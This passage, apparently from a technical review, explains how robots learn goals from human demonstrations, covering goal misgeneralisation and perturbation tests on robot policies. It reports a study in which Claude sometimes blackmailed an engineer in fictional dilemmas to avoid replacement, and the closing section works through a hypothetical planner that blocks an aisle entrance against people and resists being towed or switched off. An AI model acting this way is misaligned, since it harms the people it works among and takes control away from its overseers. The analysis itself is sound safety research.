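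If we assume that warehouse drivers mostly steer towards what they want, we can dismiss the shelf-hater, but we still can't tell from this assumption whether the driver who kept 20 centimetres to the left did so on purpose. People often agree when they make such judgements about one another, and Armstrong and Mindermann take this as a sign that people share the necessary assumptions. Someone would have to build those assumptions into the robot.

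### Asking what the driver had to do

One response is to model the surroundings explicitly. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, do this with a single state instead of a recording. Their robot enters a room where a person, Alice, has been acting for some time. It knows how actions change the room, and it looks for the reward that would make the room's present state most likely:

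P(s₀ | θ) = Σ P(τ | θ), summed over every history τ that ends in s₀.

A robot can infer the weights in Alice's reward from the state it finds. If an intact vase stands where she would often have walked, the robot infers that she avoided it on purpose, because most histories in which she doesn't care about vases end with a broken one. Shah and Krasheninnikov (2019), in *Learning preferences by looking at the world*, explain that the method infers preferences from signs of effort. Keeping a vase intact takes effort, so an intact vase is evidence of a preference. Dust isn't evidence that Alice wants a dusty vase, because it gathers whatever she wants.

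*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) explains the same inference by treating the present state as one that people chose from all the states they could have brought about. An untrodden carpet is evidence that people chose to keep off it only if they could have walked on it. Similarly, staying in the middle of the aisle would not be evidence of a driver's preference if there was nowhere else to go.

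The difference from matching states was clearest in a room with a toy train that ran around a track. Shah and colleagues compared their robot with one that penalised any change to the features of the room as it found them. The comparison robot immediately broke the train to keep it where it was. Their own robot inferred that Alice wanted the train unbroken, but it put no value on the train's location, because the train moved regardless of what she wanted. In another test, their robot observed apples in a basket and began picking apples without instructions.

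The method failed when the vase was far from any route Alice would have taken. The fact that she hadn't broken it was then no evidence that she cared about it, so the robot walked over the vase. The method also led to some spurious inferences. When one of two batteries was missing and the train was running, the robot inferred that Alice wanted the train to run and also that she disliked batteries. And because the method assumes that the present state results from what Alice wants, a messy room gives the robot no reason to tidy up.

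Shah and colleagues used small grids, known dynamics and features chosen by hand. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) replaced the known dynamics and hand-chosen features with learned models, including one that simulates a person's actions backwards in time. In a physics simulator, the algorithm reproduced a particular skill from a single state sampled while an expert was performing it. The simulator is very different from a warehouse, but the result shows that the approach doesn't depend on listing every state.

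### Modelling the driver's mistakes

Another response is to model the expert's errors. Skalse and Abate describe work that builds findings from psychology into these models, such as that people are sensitive to risk or discount the future more steeply at first than later on. In an empirical study they cite, Chan and colleagues found that wrong models of the expert caused large errors in the inferred reward, and that more accurate models reduced them. Researchers have also tried to learn the expert's biases from data, but ran into significant practical difficulties. Skalse and Abate think no model of human behaviour will ever be free of errors, except perhaps in very narrow settings (driving down an aisle may be one).

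A robot can also consider several explanations instead of settling on one. Dragan (2024), in *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, a talk on how AI systems come to pursue the wrong goals, recommends this for spurious correlations but warns that it doesn't correct systematic bias. In the aisle, a robot could consider both that the driver likes the middle and that the shelves left no choice, and a drive through an open hall would help it decide between them. The off-centre camera is harder to deal with because every drive made with it will be 20 centimetres too far to the left. Unless someone checks the camera, more recordings will only make the robot more confident in the wrong line.

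## What happens when the demonstrations cover too few situations?

If an agent uses recordings of a driver as its preferences, a state that never occurs in them has almost no probability, so the agent will try to avoid it. The agent behaves as if the driver strongly disliked that state, whether the driver avoided it on purpose or simply never encountered it. More recordings can add the missing situations, although they can't correct an error that affects every recording, such as a crooked camera.

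How strongly the agent avoids a state the driver never visited depends on the probability the designer assigns to that state. If the probability is zero, any plan that might enter the state gets an infinite penalty. A common remedy is to add one imaginary visit to every state's count. In a recording of 10,000 steps, a state with only its imaginary visit has a probability of about 1 in 10,000 and a penalty of ln 10,000 ≈ 9.2 per step. If the driver repeats the same drives until the recording is ten times longer, the penalty rises to 11.5, even though the repeated drives add no new information about what the driver wants.

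If the designer fits a bell curve instead, the penalty grows with the square of the distance from the centre line. Driving into an empty bay two metres to the left then incurs the same penalty as driving into a workbench two metres to the right.

### A pallet in the middle of the aisle

Suppose someone leaves a pallet in the middle strip of the three-strip aisle, where the driver spent 5, 90 and 5 per cent of the time. Passing it takes 10 steps in a side strip. The robot compares plans of 55 steps, the longest that the warehouse robot considered, and can predict exactly where each one leads. As before, the penalty is 0.105 for a step in the middle and 3.00 for a step at the side.

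- Driving round the pallet costs 10 × 3.00 + 45 × 0.105 ≈ 34.7.
- Stopping in front of it costs 55 × 0.105 ≈ 5.8.

A robot that can stop will therefore stop. The demonstration specified where the robot should be, but not that it should get anywhere. Looking further ahead doesn't help, because every extra step in the middle adds 0.105 to both plans and the gap stays at 28.9.

Adding distance along the aisle to the state makes little difference if the planner scores each time step separately. A driver who moved at a steady speed was equally likely to be at any distance, so waiting at the pallet scores as well as being at the far end. The planner would penalise waiting if it compared the states visited over a whole run with those in the recording. The Ghent group's robot could not stop, but it could turn round, and driving back along the middle could also score better than passing the pallet.

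The warehouse's owner might want the robot to stop, especially if the obstacle is a person. But the robot would wait just as readily in an empty aisle, because its stopping doesn't depend on recognising a problem.

### High scores for states nobody demonstrated

The opposite error is also possible. Suppose a designer fits a separate bell curve to each of the 128 numbers in the warehouse robot's latent state. The preferred state is then the one in which every number has its average value. In a demonstrated state, each number typically differs from its average by about the width of its curve, which lowers ln p by half a unit on average, or 64 units for all 128. The density at the all-average state is therefore about e⁶⁴ ≈ 6 × 10²⁷ times that of a typical demonstrated state, even though the driver may never have seen anything like it.

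Classifiers can make a similar mistake. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes one trained to tell wolves from huskies on pictures in which every wolf stood in snow. It labelled any animal in snow a wolf. A robot whose reward comes from a classifier could get a high score in an unfamiliar and dangerous aisle that happens to have the right floor markings.

### A goal that is too narrow and a goal learned wrongly

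The robot in front of the pallet is pursuing the goal its designer gave it, but that goal was too narrow. Better learning would not help, because stopping scores best under that goal. An agent can also learn the wrong goal from correct feedback. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls the first problem *goal misspecification* and the second *goal misgeneralisation*.

Shah and colleagues count a failure as goal misgeneralisation only if the agent competently pursues a different goal in the new situation and could still achieve the intended one there, with at most a little extra tuning. A robot that spins helplessly in a new aisle doesn't meet this definition. But suppose a yellow line ran down the middle of the aisle during the recording, and the robot's latent state mainly tracks the line. The recording fitted both the intended goal and following the line, and training produced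 the second. In an aisle where the line runs beside the shelves, the robot will skilfully drive beside them.

Shah and colleagues give the example of a flight-booking assistant that learns from two of Alice's choices. Both times, she took a non-stop night flight over flights with a stop, although one of those was cheaper and another left by day. She dislikes stops most, but she also dislikes night flights and high prices. A reward that favours night flights and high prices predicts the same two choices, as long as it penalises stops heavily enough. An assistant that learns this reward later books the worst flight available. The example was constructed by hand, so it shows that the failure can happen but not how often it does.

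### Following a bad example

The same paper reports an experiment in which the agent learned from reward with a demonstrator beside it. The agent had to visit five coloured spheres in the right order, in a simulated world 32 metres across with obstacles. It received a reward for each correct visit and a penalty for each wrong one. During training, an expert bot that knew the order was often present. The agent got no reward for following the bot, although its training included predicting the bot's position. The agent learned to follow the bot and to remember the order after the bot had left.

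Shah and colleagues then replaced the expert with a bot that always went to a wrong sphere next. Over 100 test worlds, the agent kept following the bot and scored far worse than an agent moving at random. It could observe its penalties, so it had the information it needed to stop. When the researchers turned its view upside down, it got stuck, which did less damage than competently following the bot.

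Two of their other experiments used only reward, without a demonstrator. In Monster Gridworld, agents earned points for apples and could collect shields against monsters. Agents trained on 25-step runs almost always had monsters around during training. In 200-step runs, they often destroyed all the monsters but kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. Training on 100-step runs fixed this.

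The other experiment repeated earlier work on CoinRun, a game in which the coin is normally at the far right of each level. When the researchers moved the coin to the middle, agents usually ran past it to the end. Making the coin invisible hardly changed their scores, which suggests they only hit it by accident. Agents that trained with the coin anywhere in the last 20 per cent of the level learned to find it wherever it was.

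### How rare can the informative cases be?

The CoinRun result suggests that a little variety may be enough. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, measured how much. They trained a simulated mouse with reward alone, in three kinds of maze where a tempting wrong goal usually coincided with the right one:

- The mouse had to reach some cheese, which was usually in the top left corner.
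- The mouse had to reach some cheese, which was usually on a dish.
- The mouse had to open chests with keys. There were usually more chests than keys, so collecting every key made sense.

Ordinary training maximises the average reward over a fixed mix of mazes. Suppose the cheese is away from the corner in 1 in 1,000 mazes, and reaching it earns a reward of 1. A mouse that always runs to the corner loses at most 0.001 in average reward, so training gives it almost no incentive to change.

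The alternative uses *regret*, which is the best reward achievable in a maze minus the reward the agent gets there. The corner-seeking mouse has a regret of up to 1 whenever the cheese is elsewhere. In *minimax regret* training, an adversary picks the mazes where regret is highest, and the agent learns to reduce it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that an agent whose highest regret is close to the lowest possible also gets close to the best average reward under any mix of the mazes. An agent that gets close to the best average reward in training has no such guarantee if the informative mazes are rare enough.

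The experiments varied the share of informative mazes from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10. Ordinary training needed about 10 per cent to learn the right goal in the corner and key tasks, and 1 per cent in the dish task. All the regret-based methods learned the right goal in the corner task with 1 per cent, and some with less. But the adversary has to estimate the best achievable reward. In the key task, one regret-based method did worse than ordinary training when the adversary used the agent's best score so far as its estimate, because agents rarely reached a high score by chance.

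These methods assume that the reward is reliable in the rare mazes, as Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge. A recording provides no reward for a maze the driver never entered, so a designer with only recordings would have to record the driver in that maze too.

### Preferences that training never asked for

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) studied what agents do when faced with a choice that never arose in training. They trained 298 agents, again with reward alone, to reach an object of one colour and shape in a maze. Some then trained on a second object. Brown and Young tested every agent on all 276 pairs of 24 objects, in 100 mazes per pair.

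The agents chose fairly consistently. Brown and Young used three quarters of the pairs to give each object a chess-style rating for each agent. For 89.7 per cent of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties, the ratings correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often.

The detailed analysis covers the 108 agents that trained without any distracting objects. Shape usually influenced these agents more than colour. Agents also kept preferences from earlier goals. An agent that trained on a blue diamond and then on a cross still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds. When the two goals shared a feature, training on the second goal strengthened the agent's preference for that feature and taught it less about the new feature. An agent that went from a red diamond to a red cross valued red more, but valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross.

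Brown and Young also built a simple model of how these preferences form, fitted it to agents with one goal, and used it to predict the choices of agents with two goals. The KL divergence between the actual and predicted choices averaged 0.19, compared with 0.38 for a model that treated all outcomes as equally likely. All the agents had the same network design, and each training sequence produced only one agent, so the preference for shape may not carry over to other networks. If demonstrations work in the same way, which nobody tested here, a second batch of recordings could strengthen what the robot wrongly learned from the first.

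### Training close to the test

Experiments on language models provide evidence about demonstrations. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) investigated why Claude, Anthropic's language model, sometimes behaved badly in fictional dilemmas. In one, the model could blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22 per cent of the time, averaged over three such tests.

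The researchers first used a form of behaviour cloning, training the model to reproduce about 10,000 example responses to dilemmas very similar to those in the test. The assistant behaved well in every example, but misbehaviour fell only to 15 per cent. When the responses also included reasoning about ethics, it fell to about 3 per cent, and with a larger set of examples to about 1 per cent. However, training on dilemmas so close to the test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits, which covered a wider range of situations.

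A different set of examples, in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave thoughtful advice, worked better. With 3 million tokens (word fragments) of this advice, the model did as well on the dilemmas as with 85 million tokens of examples close to the test, and it had the best overall result in the audit. The preparation of the advice mattered as well as its coverage. Misbehaviour was 19 per cent when the researchers skipped the last step, in which Claude rewrote each response to fit Anthropic's written principles.

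Kutasov and colleagues think the original problem was a gap in the safety training, which was mostly conversations where the model could not use tools. In the dilemmas, the model could act on its own, and they suggest it fell back on what it had learned earlier from ordinary text, including stories about badly behaved AIs. In one of the tests, Claude misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario was not named Claude. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that two models with identical training on good behaviour can end up with different values, depending on the documents they trained on beforehand.

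A cloned model won't necessarily avoid situations that its demonstrations left out. It has no preference distribution to steer it away from them, so its earlier training determines what it does there.

### Recording recoveries and rare cases

If the preferences are a single fixed distribution over strips, recording more drives around pallets won't get the robot past one unless the driver spends more time in a side strip than in the middle. Suppose the extra drives raise the time in each side strip from 5 to 10 per cent. Going round the pallet now scores 33.1 and stopping scores 12.3. The robot picks the plan with the lower score, so it still stops. If the driver spent a third of the time in each strip, the two plans would tie.

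The extra recordings help if the preferences depend on the current state, as they did for the mountain car that learned from successive observations, and if that state includes the pallet. Suppose the driver stayed in place in only 1 of every 100 steps when a pallet was ahead. Waiting then carries a penalty of 4.6 per step, while moving on as the driver did carries a very small one, so the robot goes around the pallet.

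Someone still has to think of including pallets in the demonstrations. DAgger, in which the expert labels states that the learner reaches, uncovers some of the missing cases, but it can't reveal an obstacle that first appears after training. Shah and colleagues think the main difficulty is anticipating all the relevant kinds of variety.

They also discuss keeping every goal that fits the data and asking a person when those goals lead to different choices. The flight assistant would notice that its two explanations of Alice's choices lead to different flights, and ask her. This could make an agent ask too often, because at least one explanation will nearly always lead to a different choice from the rest.

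### Widening the preferences when the robot is stuck

Xu, Bilaloglu and colleagues (2026), in *Ergodic Imitation for Adaptive Exploration around Demonstrations*, let the preference distribution change while the robot is moving. Their method builds on ergodic control, which plans a path so that the share of time spent in each place matches a target distribution. It uses only the demonstrated states, not the actions, and works as follows:

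1. The robot finds the demonstrated state closest to its own and notes when it occurred in the demonstration.
2. It compares that time with a clock that advances while the robot keeps up.
3. If the robot falls too far behind, the clock stops and the target distribution spreads out, mostly to the sides of the demonstrated path.
4. The robot plans a path that covers the wider target. The calculation includes its last ten paths, so searching somewhere new scores better than going back over the same ground.
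5. Once the robot gets past the obstacle, the target narrows again and draws it back to the demonstrated path.

Widening the target distribution would not be enough to move the robot at the pallet. It lowers the penalty for the side strips, but never below the penalty for the middle. To get the robot moving, the method must also compare whole paths with the target, because a parked robot covers the target poorly.

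Xu and colleagues tested the method in a two-dimensional maze. They collected demonstrations in one layout, then moved the gaps in the walls to 50 different positions and counted how often the agent reached the goal within 1,000 steps. They state that methods which retrieve or generate demonstrated movements would never succeed when a wall blocks the way, but they did not test any. Searching beside the path was harmless in the maze, but a driver may have had a good reason to keep away from the sides of a warehouse aisle, and the widened distribution still makes those places more acceptable.

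### Adding a reward

The robot arms that learned from five demonstrations and a reward used a measure that Nguyen and colleagues call *preference regret*. A learned model predicts both where the robot's actions will lead and which states a successful run would pass through. For each imagined step, the robot's training reward is

R = r − (r* − r) + αH.

Here r is the task reward predicted for the robot's own state, and r* is the reward predicted for the preferred state. The difference in brackets is the preference regret. H is the entropy of the predicted state, and its weight α is only about 0.0003. Preference regret compares the robot with its learned preferences, not with the best possible behaviour as regret did in the maze experiments.

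Suppose a robot at the pallet earns 1 for reaching the far end, and the preferred run gets there. Ignoring the small entropy bonus, a robot that waits has r = 0 and r* = 1 at the last step, so R = −1. A robot that goes round has R = 1. If the demonstrations are poor and the robot finds something better, r exceeds r* and the regret term raises R.

The formula simplifies to 2r − r* + αH. If the preferred run doesn't depend on what the robot does, r* is the same for every action, and preference regret only doubles the weight on the task reward. The demonstrations also influence the robot through its policy, which receives the preferred state as an input, and through training, which penalises departures from the expert's actions. Nguyen and colleagues compared whole systems, so their results don't show how much preference regret itself contributed.

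On 32 simulated tasks, with a million steps of practice and four trials per method, their system had the highest average success rate or tied for it every time. It almost always succeeded on many of the tasks, but it succeeded only 30 per cent of the time at soccer and 8 per cent at inserting a peg from the side. On one real robot arm, it reached a target position in 34 per cent of attempts, compared with 29 per cent for the next best method, a difference well within the variation between trials. On the other arm, it picked up a block in 89 per cent of attempts, compared with 81 per cent.

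The researchers changed the goal between episodes in most of the simulated tasks, and added noise to the robot's actions in the rest, so that small errors would be more likely to build up. The robots had practised under these conditions before the final measurements, so the success rates do not show how they would handle an obstacle that first appeared after training.

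## What do pushes and other perturbations test, and what do they miss?

A *perturbation* is a deliberate change to an agent, its starting point, its sensors or its surroundings, made to see how the agent's behaviour changes. Çatal and colleagues reported only one perturbation for the warehouse robot, a push, after which it returned to the middle of the aisle.

The recovery rules out the possibility that the robot was replaying the driver's commands without using its camera. If a push turned such a robot by 10 degrees, it would drift 1.7 metres sideways over the next 10 metres and hit the shelves of a 3-metre-wide aisle. So the warehouse robot was correcting its course, and it could get back to its preferred states from nearby ones.

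Recovery from a push doesn't show that the states a robot prefers are the ones its designers intended. A robot that learned from a crooked camera would return just as reliably to a path 20 centimetres left of the middle. If a line ran down the middle of the floor and the robot had learned to follow it, the robot would return to the line, and its recovery would look the same as that of a robot that had learned to stay in the middle.

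### Competence and goals

A push mainly tests *competence*, meaning whether the agent can keep doing what it was doing when conditions get harder. To test the *goal*, we need a change that makes different possible goals lead to different behaviour.

Suppose a robot has learned to drive down a 3-metre-wide aisle with a line painted along its centre. It can drive, turn and stop. Any of four goals would explain what it does: staying midway between the shelves, matching the camera view stored from the demonstration, following the line, or reaching the far end. The table gives the behaviour we would expect from each goal under five perturbations.

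| Perturbation | Stay midway | Reproduce the view | Follow the line | Reach the far end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push 30 cm to the left | Returns to the middle | Returns to the middle | Returns to the middle | Drives on, perhaps back in the middle |
| Line moved 50 cm to the left | Stays in the middle | Stays near the middle | Moves 50 cm left | Drives straight on |
| Right-hand shelf moved 1 m outwards | Moves 50 cm right | Stays near its old path | Stays on the line | Drives straight on |
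| New aisle with different shelves and no line | Drives down the middle | Unclear, as no view matches well | Unclear, as there is no line | Drives to the end |
| Pallet in the middle | Stops or turns back | Turns back | Stops or turns back | Drives round it |

The robot would respond to the push in the same way under three of the four goals. If its goal were to reach the far end, it might instead carry on 30 centimetres off centre, so a precise record of its path could distinguish that goal from the other three. But a push usually turns a robot as well as moving it, and steering away from the shelf could bring this robot back to the middle too. A report that the robot recovered would then fit all four goals.

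Moving the line identifies a line-follower, moving the shelf identifies a robot that stays midway, and the pallet test identifies one whose goal is to reach the far end. Together, these three tests separate every pair of goals in the table. The new-aisle test is harder to interpret, because a robot that gets lost there may have no line to follow or may not recognise the shelves.

We can put rough numbers on the difference between the tests. Suppose each of the four goals starts with a probability of 25 per cent. If recovery from the push is 95 per cent likely under every goal, seeing the robot recover leaves all four at 25 per cent. Now suppose someone moves the line and the robot stays in the middle. Say this was 90 per cent likely if the robot's goal is to stay midway or to reach the far end, 70 per cent likely if its goal is to match the view, and 5 per cent likely if its goal is to follow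 the line. The probability of line-following drops to 2 per cent, while the other three goals end up between 27 and 35 per cent.

Failing a push test doesn't show which goal a robot has either, because a robot that hits a shelf after a hard push may have the right goal but steer poorly. A test can help distinguish between goals only if the agent could still carry out each of them. For the same reason, a failure counts as goal misgeneralisation only when the agent remains competent.

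### What happens when conditions get harder?

Çatal and colleagues reported none of the other four tests. Most of the current evidence on perturbed robots comes from *vision-language-action models*, networks that take camera images and a written instruction and output movements, usually for a robot arm. These models mostly learn by copying the actions in demonstrations. They don't store a distribution over preferred states, so their results apply only partly to robots that do.

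Many of the tests build on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks in which an arm moves household objects. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models while varying the layout of the objects, the position of the external camera, the arm's starting pose, the wording of the instruction, the lighting, the background and the amount of noise in the images. *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (Wang, Rao and colleagues, September 2026) used the same perturbations on six newer models. The table gives success rates, in per cent, for two models from each study.

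| Model | Study | No change | Camera moved | Arm starts elsewhere | Lighting | Background |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | Fei and colleagues | 97.1 | 59.7 | 37.2 | 85.8 | 92.4 |
| π0 | Fei and colleagues | 94.2 | 15.8 | 6.6 | 79.6 | 78.5 |
| π0.5 | Wang and colleagues | 96.5 | 70.6 | 75.1 | 96.8 | 95.8 |
| GR00T N1.7 | Wang and colleagues | 97.9 | 64.4 | 38.4 | 94.9 | 93.7 |

The newer models do better, but changes to camera position and starting pose still reduce success the most. Averaged over all six models, success was 58 per cent with a moved camera and 60 per cent with a changed starting pose, compared with 95 per cent under different lighting. A second camera on the arm's wrist helps, because its view doesn't change when the external camera moves. A version of OpenVLA-OFT without the wrist camera succeeded only 16.8 per cent of the time when the external camera moved.

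Success under normal conditions poorly predicted success under perturbation. The six newer models were within 1.6 percentage points of one another on the unchanged tasks, but ranged from 70.7 to 85.3 per cent when averaged over the six perturbations that don't involve language. Xiaomi-Robotics-0, which had the highest score on the unchanged tasks, came fifth under perturbation. Two of the six models also use learned predictions of future video or dynamics, which makes them somewhat more like the warehouse robot, and they came second and last. The models differ in size and training data, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of prediction, but it gives no reason to think that a world model alone makes a robot robust.

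Moving the arm before it starts is the most like a push of all these changes. In *Retrieve to Act*, Pham, Dao and colleagues (2026) tested GR00T N1.7 on ten multi-step LIBERO tasks with increasingly large displacements. Its success rate fell from 82 per cent with a total offset across the joints of 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees) to 11 per cent at 0.5 radians (about 29 degrees). Someone who tested only small offsets would have concluded that it recovers well.

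Pham and colleagues then added a system that first moves the arm to a starting pose like those in the demonstrations. While the policy runs, the system also blends the policy's movements with similar ones from the recordings. With this system, success fell only from 93 to 81 per cent over the same range. Under shifted starts, the system succeeded 87.5 per cent of the time when it moved the arm first and 49.9 per cent when it didn't. This suggests that the original failures were mostly failures of competence. The policy could often do the task once the arm was in a familiar pose, but it couldn't get the arm there by itself.

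A real two-armed robot showed the same weakness. When it had to put a banana in a pot and cover it, GR00T N1.7 succeeded 60 per cent of the time from normal starting poses and 30 per cent from poses outside the demonstrated range. With the added system, it succeeded 80 per cent of the time from both. On a task with a cube and a drawer, shifted starting poses lowered success from 55 to 10 per cent without the system and from 85 to 45 per cent with it.

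*LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest of these studies, testing seven models under 22 perturbations at three strengths, in 93,800 runs. Some perturbations affect the arm's movements, for example by delaying or dropping commands. Success rates ranged from 79 to 97 per cent without perturbations and from 39.7 to 62.7 per cent with them.

Models that did equally well under normal conditions often failed in different ways. OpenVLA-OFT kept 60.5 per cent of its normal success rate under mild motion blur but only 2.2 per cent under strong blur, while TBD-VLA kept about 68 per cent at all three blur strengths. Adding distracting text to the instruction nearly eliminated success for two models even at the mildest setting, while the other five kept at least about 60 per cent of their normal success rates.

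None of the 22 perturbations changes the task or the definition of success. A high score therefore shows that a policy can still do the task. But a policy that had learned to reach for a fixed spot on the table could also score well, as long as the object stayed there.

### What happens when the right behaviour changes?

Fei and colleagues separated these possibilities by splitting their layout test in two. Adding objects to the scene made little difference to five of the models, which suggests they had learned to pick out the right object. But performance dropped significantly when the researchers moved the target, and they concluded that the models had memorised where it usually was.

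An August 2026 experiment tested a very simple change, swapping two objects. In *What Does It Take For A Generalist Robot Policy To Adapt*, Kowshik, Venkataraman and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned π0.5 on a single demonstration of each task, then let it practise with a reward for success. On five tasks, its success rate rose from 38.9 per cent after the demonstration to 88.7 per cent after practice. When the two objects started in each other's places, it never succeeded, before or after practice.

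Practice made the policy much more reliable at the original task but didn't help at all with the swap. It did help somewhat when the researchers changed the shape of the objects. On four other tasks, practice raised the success rate with new shapes from 6.3 per cent to 29 per cent.

Kowshik and colleagues suggest that objects in new places may need handling in ways that are hard to learn from one demonstration. The policy may instead have been aiming for a place, not an object. A success rate of zero fits both explanations, so we would need to know where the gripper went to tell them apart. If it closed where the object used to be, the policy was aiming for the old position. If it reached the right object but mishandled it, the problem was competence.

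Changing the instruction tests the goal more directly. Fei and colleagues found that rewording instructions did less damage than most of their other perturbations, but this doesn't show that the models understood language well. When they gave OpenVLA-OFT no instruction at all, its success on one group of tasks hardly changed, so it must have been working out what to do from the scene. When they replaced "pick up the alphabet soup" with "pick up the tomato sauce", the models' success fell almost to zero, and the models tended to carry out the original task.

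Later models have the same problem. *Leap-VLA* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reports results on LIBERO-PRO, another set of LIBERO variations. Five existing models succeeded between 86 and 97 per cent of the time when the instruction was reworded without changing its meaning, but only between 0 and 6.8 per cent of the time when the task itself changed. π0.5, for example, fell from 95.8 to 0.8 per cent. The paper's own model did better on changed tasks, at 20.4 per cent.

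In both recorded failures at turning off a stove, Yang and colleagues' model turned the stove on, which was the task it had trained on. In two of six recorded failures at putting a wine bottle on the stove, it took the bottle back to the rack from its training. On the original tasks, it failed differently, by letting the bottle slip.

These few recorded cases show what reverting looks like, but not how common it is. A policy that turns the stove on when told to turn it off can already operate a stove, so more practice operating one would not fix the problem.

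In another test, the instructions mentioned objects that weren't there. Policies trained only on successful demonstrations kept handling whatever was in front of them. Yang and colleagues say this happens because such training never includes a case where the right response is to do nothing. After they added examples of staying still, the arm moved in about 41 per cent of video frames on these impossible tasks.

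They also trained the model to write a judgement on whether the instruction fitted the scene, and used that judgement to block movement when it didn't. The first version blocked every run, including all 20 in which the task was possible, so it would have looked perfect if they had tested it only on impossible tasks. In its training data, every impossible task came from one set of scenes and every possible task from others, so it had learned to recognise the scenes. After they balanced the data, it blocked 166 of 180 impossible runs and none of the 20 possible ones.

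### Which of these results apply to preferred states?

A robot with a preference distribution can fail differently from a robot that copies actions. Suppose someone knocks the warehouse robot's camera so that it points 5 degrees to the right. A policy that copies actions may steer badly because every view is slightly unfamiliar. A robot that matches its views to a preference distribution can bring the aisle back to the centre of the picture by turning its body 5 degrees to the left. It would then move about 9 centimetres closer to the left-hand shelf for every metre it travelled, and probably settle on a path left of the middle. If someone pushed it, it would return to that off-centre path.

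The warehouse robot takes no written instruction, so the closest equivalent to changing its task is replacing its preferences. An engineer could record a drive 50 centimetres to the left of the middle, store it as the new preference distribution and change nothing else. If the robot still drove down the middle, something other than the stored preferences would be keeping it there, such as its small set of possible manoeuvres or the heavy weight its planner gives to predictable images. The TurtleBot in Yokozawa and colleagues' experiments passes a version of this test whenever it reaches the place shown in a new photograph.

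An engineer can also test stored preferences without driving the robot. For one trial, Çatal and colleagues show an image that the decoder reconstructs from the preferred latent state. People can check the goal by looking at this image, but they can't tell from it which features matter to the planner. To find out, an engineer could encode photographs of altered aisles and calculate each one's divergence from the preferences. If moving the line by 50 centimetres raises the divergence more than moving the robot by 50 centimetres does, the robot's goal depends heavily on the line. A policy that has only learned which action to take allows no equivalent measurement.

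### What should a perturbation test report?

The size of the perturbation should come first, since a policy may cope with 6 degrees and fail at 29. It also helps to fix the sizes before seeing any results, as Wang, Liu and colleagues did in *RoboCasa-Shift* (October 2026), which tested a policy called GR00T N1.5 in simulated kitchens. They chose three sizes for each type of perturbation. For example, they turned the external camera by up to 2, 6 or 10 degrees, or dimmed the lights to 80, 60 or 40 per cent of normal intensity.

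To make sure that any failures came from the perturbation, they also kept only the four of 16 candidate tasks that the policy completed at least 12 times out of 20 under normal conditions. They left out two other policies that succeeded only once and twice in 40 normal attempts.

Every perturbed run had a matching normal run with the same kitchen, objects, starting position and random seed, for a total of 1,040 runs. One camera change left the overall success rate the same, but comparing the matched runs showed that 8 of the 80 pairs had different outcomes, with four going from success to failure and four from failure to success.

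Matching also makes the comparison more precise. If the outcome changes in 8 of 80 pairs, the 95 per cent margin of error on the difference in success rates is about 7 percentage points. With two unmatched sets of 80 runs and a success rate of about 70 per cent, the margin would be about 14 points.

Wang, Rao and colleagues ran every test in their six-model comparison three times. They point out that the spread between repetitions doesn't show how much the results would change with different tasks or a newly trained copy of the model.

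The number of trials matters even more for a physical robot, because pushing it ten thousand times is impractical. If a robot recovers from 10 pushes out of 10, its true failure rate could still be as high as 26 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Ruling out a failure rate above 5 per cent with the same confidence would take 59 recoveries in a row, and the result would apply only to pushes like those in the test.

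A report should also describe the kind of failure. In RoboCasa-Shift, the medium camera change and the mildest blur both lowered the success rate by 18.8 percentage points. But 19 per cent of the new failures with the camera change came before the policy completed the first step of the task, compared with 36.4 per cent with the blur. Wang, Liu and colleagues caution that the first unfinished step isn't necessarily where the failure began.

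Finally, the report should include what the agent did instead. In one of Pham and colleagues' runs with a shifted start, the arm headed for the microwave without picking up the mug it was supposed to put inside. In the warehouse, "did not return to the middle" could describe a robot that hit a shelf, one that followed a line someone had moved, or one that stopped at a pallet. The first needs better steering, the second needs recordings in which the line and the middle don't coincide, and the third needs a goal that includes getting to the other end.

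## Is a capable agent safe if its goal comes from human behaviour?

Designers can build two kinds of agent from a recording of human behaviour. An *imitator* predicts what the human would do in the current situation and does it. A *state-seeking planner* takes the states the human visited as its goal and looks for any actions that lead to them. The warehouse robot was a state-seeking planner, but it could only drive straight, turn left or turn right. A more capable planner could reach the driver's states in more ways, including ways the driver would never have used.

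### What a better planner could do in the aisle

Suppose a robot can plan a whole day ahead and push objects around. Its preferences come from the driver who spent 5, 90 and 5 per cent of the time in the three strips, so the penalty for a step at the side is 2.89 higher than for a step in the middle. Each person who walks down the aisle forces the robot aside for 5 steps, which adds about 14.5 to the penalty. Pushing a pallet across the entrance would keep everyone out, but it takes 20 steps at the side, which adds about 58. Blocking the entrance therefore gives a lower total penalty if the robot expects at least five visitors. No driver ever did this, but the score includes no penalty for the blocking itself.

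The robot might also resist being towed away. If the storeroom never appears in the recording, each step there might carry a penalty of 9.2, as in the earlier example of a state with only an imaginary visit. A thousand steps in the storeroom would add up to 9,200, compared with 105 for staying in the middle, so the planner would choose a lot of awkward driving over being towed. Whether the robot would also resist being switched off depends on how the designer scores being off. If "off" is scored as another state the driver never visited, the robot will avoid it. If the planner stops counting when the robot is off, every later step adds no penalty, and the robot will try to get itself switched off.

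Adding features to the state can prevent some of this. Recording whether the entrance is clear would discourage the robot from blocking it, since it was clear in every demonstration, but the robot could still keep people out by driving at them. More precise measurements of position, heading or speed wouldn't help, because a robot that has blocked the entrance can then drive perfectly.

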